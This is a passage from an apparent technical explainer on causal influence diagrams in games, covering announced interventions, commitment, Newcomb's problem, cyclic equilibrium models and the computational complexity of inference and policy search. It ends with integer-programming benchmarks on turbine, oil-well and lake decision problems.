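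A firm that knows about the change beforehand rejects all graduates, because it gets −1 from hiring one and −0.2 from rejecting one. Workers then get −1.8, so the requirement hurts them, whereas a surprise requirement hurts the firm.

In the mechanised graph, the surprise intervention fixes the worker's education and deletes the arrows into it. The announced intervention instead fixes the worker's *rule*, which has an arrow to the firm's rule, so the effect can spread to the firm's choice.

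As with predictions, the answer to the post-policy question is a set of values. Some claims hold in both equilibria. For example, a surprise requirement leaves at least 60% of graduates without a job in either one. The pre-policy question has a single answer here because the firm has only one best response to graduates once everyone attends.

Hammond and colleagues work through the version in which half of all workers are hard-working. If an announced lottery sends a random half of workers to university, a degree is no longer evidence of temperament. The firm hires everyone, and the average worker gets 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. For a surprise order that sends everybody to university, they give the worker's possible payoffs as −1.5 and 3.5. Every value in between is also possible, because in the equilibrium where nobody attends, the firm may plan to hire any share of graduates from none to all.

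Counterfactuals about announced changes raise a further problem because the players might have reached a different equilibrium in the changed game, even though evidence about what happened may reveal which one they reached in the original. Hammond and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. They adopt the simpler one, which recalculates every rule from scratch and so ignores the evidence about the old equilibrium. The other keeps as many of the old rules as possible, for example any that the change could not have affected.

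The same distinction matters when people use causal graphs to predict the effects of business decisions. *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory* (2015) discusses an analysis that used a causal graph of queries, bids and prices to predict how a new method for scoring advertisements on the Bing search engine would change revenue. The calculation assumes that the rest of the system stays the same. This may be reasonable for the first day, but advertisers can later change their bids in response to the new scores.

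### Commitment

A player may want to commit publicly to a decision rule. Suppose the firm publishes the code of its automated hiring system and cannot change it afterwards. The system hires 39% of graduates and nobody else. University is then worth 5 × 0.39 − 1 = 0.95 to a hard worker and 5 × 0.39 − 2 = −0.05 to a lazy one, so only hard workers go. The firm gets 0.2 × (0.39 × 3 − 0.61 × 1) = 0.112 per applicant, compared with −0.2 in either equilibrium.

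The promise works only because it is binding, since a firm that met only hard-working graduates would rather hire them all.

In the mechanised graph, commitment removes the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's rule and keeps the one in the other direction, so the cycle disappears. An information link from the job offer to the worker's decision could not represent this, because it would create a cycle in the diagram and because the worker sees the firm's rule, not the offer. The modeler can instead add an earlier decision in which the firm chooses a rule to publish, with an information link to the worker's decision. A standard diagram allows only finitely many options, so the firm might have to choose a whole percentage.

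*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) calls this way of choosing "first mover rationality". A first mover picks the rule that gives it the highest expected utility when the others respond with their own best rules. If the others are indifferent between several best responses, the definition assumes they choose the one that is best for the first mover. The firm would therefore promise to hire exactly 40% of graduates, which leaves lazy workers indifferent, and count on them to stay away. A cautious firm would promise to hire slightly fewer, so that lazy workers strictly prefer to stay away.

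The deterrence game shows why a threat may need a commitment. After an attack, the defender loses 1,000 by retaliating and 1 by doing nothing, so a defender who was still free to choose would not retaliate. A visible commitment to retaliate solves this problem, because a sensible adversary then attacks only a defender who is bluffing. Vonk and colleagues show that this version also has an equilibrium in which the defender bluffs because the adversary plans to attack in any case, but subgame perfection rules it out because the adversary's threat to attack a committed defender is empty.

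A visible commitment can be a disadvantage. In matching pennies, a player who commits to heads always loses to an opponent who sees the commitment. Committing to a fair coin toss is safe, because the opponent still cannot tell how the coin will land.

### Newcomb's problem

A rule can also influence others without being announced if they can predict it. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about people who take one box and about people who take both.

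The recommendation depends on how we draw the connection between the choice and the prediction:

| Arrows | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Act → prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Disposition → act and prediction, with the act as an intervention | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| Policy → act and prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In the second row, p is the probability that the opaque box is full, which the act cannot change.

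**An arrow from the act to the prediction** favours taking one box. A standard influence diagram allows this arrow, even though it runs backwards in time, because the format forbids only cycles. But the diagram treats a decision as an intervention, so the arrow means that the agent can change a prediction made yesterday. Few people on either side of the debate believe this. Supporters of evidential decision theory get the same expected payoffs by instead treating the act as evidence about the prediction. For them, taking one box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

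**A common cause** explains more naturally how the predictor could succeed. Some earlier fact about the agent, such as their disposition, leads to both the act and the prediction. An ordinary Bayesian network can represent this if the act is a chance node. Conditioning on the act then gives the figures in the first row, while intervening on it deletes the arrow from disposition to act and gives the figures in the second.

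A standard influence diagram cannot represent an agent's disposition as a cause of the decision, because an arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the parent's value. If we leave the arrow out, the act and the prediction are independent under every policy, so the diagram cannot represent the predictor's accuracy. If we include it, the act and prediction can be correlated, but taking both boxes is still best for an agent of either disposition.

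The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. A friend who could see inside would always advise it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper defended this causal view in 1978. Its supporters often compare the problem to a case in which a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, and smoking is harmless. Giving up smoking would then be good news about one's genes but would not lower the risk of cancer.

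Evidential decision theorists can reply that the smoker already feels the taste for smoking. If the gene affects the choice only through this taste, a smoker who has noticed the taste learns nothing more about the gene from the choice. Conditioning on the choice then gives no more reason to quit than intervening on it does, which is none. The same reasoning would favour taking both boxes if the agent could observe every feature of their own disposition that the predictor used. The two theories differ only when the act itself provides further evidence.

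**An arrow from the policy to the prediction** fits a predictor who can examine how the agent decides, for instance by reading a program's code. A standard influence diagram excludes this arrow because it has no node for the decision rule and its chance tables must stay the same whatever the policy. A mechanised graph does have a node for the decision rule. Changing the rule before the prediction favours taking one box, while changing only the act afterwards, from one box to two, gains $1,000.

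Most defenders of taking both boxes accept that someone who could make a binding commitment before the prediction should commit to one box. They deny that an agent who made no commitment should therefore leave $1,000 behind. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even this agent should take one box, because agents should choose as if setting the output of their decision procedure wherever it occurs, including in the predictor's model of them.

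People who take one box also point out that they usually leave with more money. David Lewis replied in 1981 that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational choices, so the payouts do not show that those choices are rational. This reply will not persuade someone who judges an agent by its policy. The three graphs make the disagreement precise, but they do not settle whether the rational choice is the best act given the past or the act prescribed by the best policy.

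In the special case where the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent, the simulated and real choices follow the same rule, as do the absent-minded driver's choices at the two exits. If the agent cannot tell whether it is simulated or real, even causal reasoning can favour taking one box. In the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to add the million, while in reality it gives up only $1,000.

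### Equilibrium as a cycle

The causal calculations so far start from an acyclic diagram and treat the choice of rules separately. Other models put the players' responses to one another into the equations, so an equilibrium is a solution of a cyclic system.

Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. The payoffs are:

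| | Second player: opera | Second player: football |
|---|---|---|
| First player: opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player: football | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Each player's probability of choosing the opera is a function of the other's. The two equations have three joint solutions: both players go to the opera, both go to the football, or the first chooses the opera with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. The model gives a separate probability distribution for each solution but does not determine which one applies.

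It does require a choice about ties. If the second player goes to the opera with probability 1/3, both events are worth 2/3 to the first player, so any probability is a best response, but a function can return only one. The third solution exists only if the first player's function returns 2/3 in this case and the second player's function returns 1/3 when the first player goes to the opera with probability 2/3. If either function returned a probability of 1 for the opera at its tie, this solution would disappear. Hammond and colleagues avoid the problem by using relations, which can return every best response.

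Interventions can reduce the number of solutions. If the first player commits to going to the opera, the second player's only best response is to go too. If someone instead forces the first player to go after both players have fixed their decision rules, the second player goes with probability 1, 0 or 1/3, depending on the equilibrium.

Judea Pearl's original structural causal model requires the equations to have exactly one solution. It therefore cannot represent the battle of the sexes in this way, or matching pennies with pure strategies, which has no solution. *Settable Systems* (White and Chalak, 2009) removes this requirement by giving each variable two roles. A variable's *response* is the value it takes when other variables determine it, and its *setting* is the value used to determine other variables' responses. For example, if the second player's setting is "football", the first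 player's response is also "football". This response is well defined whether or not the two players' responses are consistent with each other.

The modeler also specifies which variables respond jointly. The system describes two separate best responses if each player responds alone, and an equilibrium if both respond together. In the second case, the modeler needs a rule for selecting an equilibrium, which White and Chalak include among the system's fixed attributes. They use the same kind of selection rule for a program that fits a straight line to data. If the input never varies, many combinations of slope and intercept predict equally well, and they select a slope of zero because it makes the prediction easiest to compute.

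*Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) makes the selection rule an explicit part of the game, alongside the players, their payoffs and the type of equilibrium. An intervention can fix an action, change a payoff, add or remove players, or change the selection rule itself. The model then computes the new equilibrium, so the remaining players always adapt.

Feedback can make the effect of an intervention larger than any single equation suggests. Suppose two shops set their prices by these rules:

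- price 1 = 0.5 × price 2 + cost 1
- price 2 = 0.5 × price 1 + cost 2

If the first shop's cost rises by 3, its price rises by 4 and the other shop's by 2, because each shop responds to the other's increase by raising its own price further. If a regulator instead fixes the first shop's price 3 higher than before, the second shop's price rises by only 1.5, because the first shop can no longer respond.

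These two equations have a single solution, so the selection rule has no effect. Unique solutions also help in reading independences from the graph. Ordinary d-separation can report false independences when the graph has cycles, so Dadgostari and Nazemi use a stricter test, σ-separation. They prove it sound if every group of variables that depend on one another has a unique solution given the rest. It is not complete, so it can miss some independences.

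When a game has several equilibria, the predicted effect of an intervention can depend on the rule for selecting among them. Suppose the second player's payoff from a shared evening at the football falls from 2 to 1. Meeting at either event is still an equilibrium. If the players always keep to the football while it remains an equilibrium, nothing changes. If they select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and choose the football in a tie, they move to the opera, because the total for the football has fallen from 3 to 2 while the total for the opera is still 3. The payoffs don't determine which rule the players use, so the modeler needs evidence about how these players have coordinated in the past, or has to report both predictions.

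## How hard the diagrams are to solve

A small diagram can take a very long time to solve. Suppose 10,000 two-valued variables form a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, with an arrow from each variable to its neighbours on the right and below. No variable has more than two parents, so the Bayesian network needs only 39,601 numbers. But the standard exact method needs tables with up to 2^101 (about 2.5 × 10^30) entries to find the probability of the variable in the bottom right corner.

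### Classes of problems

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the solving time grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such algorithms can answer. Three other classes matter here:

- **NP** contains questions for which every "yes" has a proof that one can check in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Finding such a group may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed group is easy.
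- **PP** contains questions about majorities, such as whether more than half of all the ways to set some switches turn on a light. Listing the settings that work would not be a short proof, because there may be billions of them.
- **PPAD** contains search problems that always have a solution, although finding it may be hard. Imagine a huge maze of one-way corridors in which each room has at most one way in and one way out. Someone who starts in a room with no way in must eventually reach a room with no way out, but may have to walk through an exponential number of rooms first.

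A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026, but most researchers believe NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

### Eliminating variables one at a time

In the pavement network, we could find the probability that someone slips by adding up probabilities over 16 combinations of season, rain, pipe and pavement. Variable elimination instead sums over one variable at a time and keeps only the resulting table.

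Suppose winter and summer are equally likely. The chance of rain is 0.6 in winter and 0.2 in summer, and the chance of a broken pipe is 0.2 in winter and 0.1 in summer. The pavement is wet if either happens and dry otherwise. Someone slips with probability 0.25 if it is wet and never if it is dry. The steps are:

1. **Eliminate the season.** Averaging over winter and summer gives a probability of 0.07 for rain and a broken pipe, 0.33 for rain alone, 0.08 for a broken pipe alone and 0.52 for neither.
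2. **Eliminate rain and the pipe.** The pavement is wet with probability 0.07 + 0.33 + 0.08 = 0.48.
3. **Eliminate the pavement.** The probability of a slip is 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.12.

No step in this order needs a table with more than three variables, but eliminating the pavement first would require a table with four: rain, pipe, pavement and slip.

The **treewidth** of a network is one less than the number of variables in the largest table when we eliminate the variables in the best possible order. It is 2 for the pavement network and 100 for the grid. If no variable has more than one parent, the treewidth is at most 1. A variable with ten parents makes it at least 10, because the variable and its parents share a table.

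### The cost of inference

Inference time grows linearly with the size of the network if treewidth stays below a fixed limit. Without such a limit, deciding whether a given probability is greater than q is PP-complete, according to *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference* (Kwisthout and Bodlaender, 2009).

The switch example shows why inference is so hard. We can represent each switch as a fair coin flip and add a node for each part of the circuit. The light then comes on with probability greater than one half exactly when more than half of the switch settings turn it on. An algorithm that could quickly calculate probabilities in any network could therefore quickly determine whether most switch settings turn on the light in any such circuit.

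Small treewidth is enough to make inference efficient. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, concluded that it is also necessary for any algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks. Kwisthout (2015) extended the claim to finding the most probable combination of values. Both results assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is widely believed but unproven.

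The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether one can satisfy a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" all at once. It stated that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn). In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that takes time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where m is the number of conditions. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n, which refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it.

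The claim that efficient inference requires small treewidth has therefore lost its support, though it may still be true. Lance Fortnow makes this point about all the consequences of the hypothesis in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm does not make inference efficient, because its running time still grows faster than any polynomial. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat existing 3-SAT solvers in practice.

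In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch suggests replacing the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) with the weaker assumption that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c). Someone would have to work out what this implies about treewidth.

The refutation does not affect proofs that a problem is NP-hard or PP-complete, because these only compare problems with one another.

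### Finding the best policy

Fixing a policy turns an influence diagram into a Bayesian network, so calculating the policy's expected utility is an inference problem. Finding the best policy adds a search over all possible policies.

Fox and colleagues study whether a player can get an expected utility above some target when the other players' policies are fixed. With only one player, this is the problem of finding a good policy in a limited-memory influence diagram. The problem is NP^PP-complete, which means that a policy that exceeds the target is a short proof of a "yes", as in NP, but checking it can require solving a PP problem.

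When the treewidth is small, checking a policy is easy, but we still have to search for a good one, and the problem is NP-complete. For example, suppose a caterer decides whether to serve each of 50 dishes. Each guest has three wishes, such as "serve soup" or "don't serve fish", and is happy if the caterer grants at least one. A guest chosen at random will review the dinner, and the caterer gets 1 if that guest is happy and 0 otherwise.

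The diagram has a decision node for each dish and no information links. A chain of chance nodes follows the dishes in order and records who the reviewer is and whether any of their wishes has been met so far. Each node in the chain depends only on the previous one and the current dish, so the treewidth is 2. But the best policy is the menu that satisfies the most guests, and finding it is as hard as satisfying as many clauses as possible in a 3-SAT problem.

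Adding the links for perfect recall would make the diagram soluble, so the caterer could find the best rule for one decision at a time. But the rule for the last dish would then cover 2^49 situations.

The problem is easier if the player has only a few decisions and each has only a few parents. There are then few policies to compare, so the problem is PP-complete, like inference. If the treewidth is also small, the problem takes polynomial time to solve. A soluble diagram with many decisions is still easy if its treewidth is small and each decision has few parents.

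An algorithm that answers the yes-or-no question of whether some policy reaches a target utility can also be used to find an optimal policy, as long as each decision has few parents. Repeatedly halving the range of possible targets narrows down the highest achievable utility. One then tries each rule for the first decision, keeps a rule that still allows this utility, and repeats this for each remaining decision.

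### Finding and checking equilibria

Fox and colleagues prove these results for multi-agent influence diagrams:

| Problem | Difficulty in general | Effect of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Can a player do better than a given target against fixed policies? | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete with small treewidth; PP-complete with few decisions that have few parents |
| Is a given policy profile an equilibrium in behavioural policies? | coNP^PP-complete | coNP-complete with small treewidth |
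| Does an equilibrium in behavioural policies exist? | NEXPTIME-hard | Always yes with sufficient recall |
| Find an equilibrium in mixed policies | PPAD-hard | A pure equilibrium takes polynomial time with sufficient information, few parents per decision and easy best responses |

**Checking an equilibrium** reverses the roles of "yes" and "no", which is what "co" means in the table. Naming one player and a better policy for that player is enough to prove that a profile is not an equilibrium, but proving that it is one requires ruling out every better policy for every player. Even with a single player, it is hard to check that a policy is the best possible. Sufficient information does not make the general problem easier, and it stays coNP-hard even without chance variables.

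**Deciding whether an equilibrium exists** matters when players forget and randomise separately at each decision, as in the version of matching pennies where Bob forgets his first move. This problem is NEXPTIME-hard. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that checking a proof may take exponential time. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. Even without chance variables, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

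Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues measure solving time against the size of the full game tree, which can be exponentially larger than the diagram. Even by this measure, if players can forget, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and allowing small errors does not change this. With perfect recall, single-player games and two-player zero-sum games can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the tree.

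**Finding an equilibrium in mixed policies** is a search problem, because one always exists. It is PPAD-hard, because finding an equilibrium of an ordinary payoff table is PPAD-hard and any such table can be written as a diagram with one decision node and one utility node per player. For two players, this diagram has only four nodes and a treewidth of 2, so the problem can be hard even when treewidth is small. The difficulty comes from the number of options at each decision.

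An equilibrium is easier to find when a mediator gives each recommendation only as a player reaches the decision. One can find this kind of correlated equilibrium in polynomial time if the diagram has small treewidth and sufficient recall. Fox and colleagues report that nobody knows whether polynomial time is also enough when the mediator gives each player a whole policy at the start.

Blum and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether a diagram has more than one equilibrium, even if no variable has more than five parents.

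They also give an algorithm that can exploit structure within a group of decisions that all rely on one another. It starts with an altered game whose equilibrium is easy to find, then gradually undoes the alteration and follows the equilibrium as it changes. It uses inference in a Bayesian network to calculate how each change affects the payoffs, and it always finds at least one equilibrium. Koller and Milch's divide-and-conquer algorithm, by contrast, has to solve the whole group as a single game tree.

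### Integer programming in practice

These results describe the hardest cases, and practical problems are often easier. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that current tools can solve or closely approximate many practical cases of NP-complete problems. One such problem is mixed-integer linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers.

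An influence diagram can be rewritten as such a program. For the oil wildcatter with a free test, the program maximises her expected profit, 26a − 16b, where a is her choice after a positive result and b is her choice after a negative one. Each must be 1 (drill) or 0 (don't drill).

The new formulation by Terho and colleagues produces small programs of this kind. It has a variable for each combination of the decisions and the chance nodes that the decision maker observes, and averages over all other chance nodes in advance. They compare it with two earlier formulations:

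- **Decision Programming** has a variable for each combination of values of all the chance and decision nodes. This makes eight for the oil well, compared with four in the new formulation.
- **The rooted junction tree formulation** divides the diagram into overlapping groups of nodes. The size of its program grows exponentially with the treewidth.

Terho and colleagues tested the formulations on three problems:

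- **Turbine:** An operator sees estimates of the condition of a turbine and its sensor, decides whether to inspect either one, and then chooses a level of maintenance. The diagram has nine chance nodes for continuous quantities, each divided into a number of intervals.
- **Oil well:** A wildcatter decides in advance which of several tests to order, then sees the results and decides whether to drill.
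- **Lake:** A manager chooses how closely to monitor a lake's water quality and how much clean water to add. The goal is to maximise the average utility in the worst 20% of cases.

For each size of problem, they generated 50 random examples and allowed up to an hour and 16 GB of memory for each. The average times with the solver's default settings were:

| Problem | New formulation | Rooted junction tree | Decision Programming |
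|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine, 3 intervals | 2.6 s | 42 s | None solved |
| Turbine, 6 intervals | 1,111 s | None solved | None solved |
| Oil well, 6 tests | 10 s | 804 s | 1,878 s |
| Oil well, 7 tests | 107 s | None solved | None solved |
| Lake, 4 levels | 0.05 s | 1.3 s | 392 s |
| Lake, 10 levels | 1.7 s | None solved | None solved |

For the turbine with six intervals, the new program has about 70,000 variables, compared with about a million for the rooted junction tree and 90 million for Decision Programming.

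Modelers can shrink a program further by first removing information links that d-separation shows to be useless. Terho and colleagues warn that this is safe only when the goal is to maximise expected utility, because a link that cannot raise expected utility may still help improve the worst cases.

The new formulation still grows exponentially with the number of decisions and observed chance nodes, and it ran out of memory with eight oil tests. The rooted junction tree formulation is more efficient when the wildcatter can see each test result before choosing the next test. It also works very well for problems that repeat the same structure over time, such as the pig breeder's monthly decisions.
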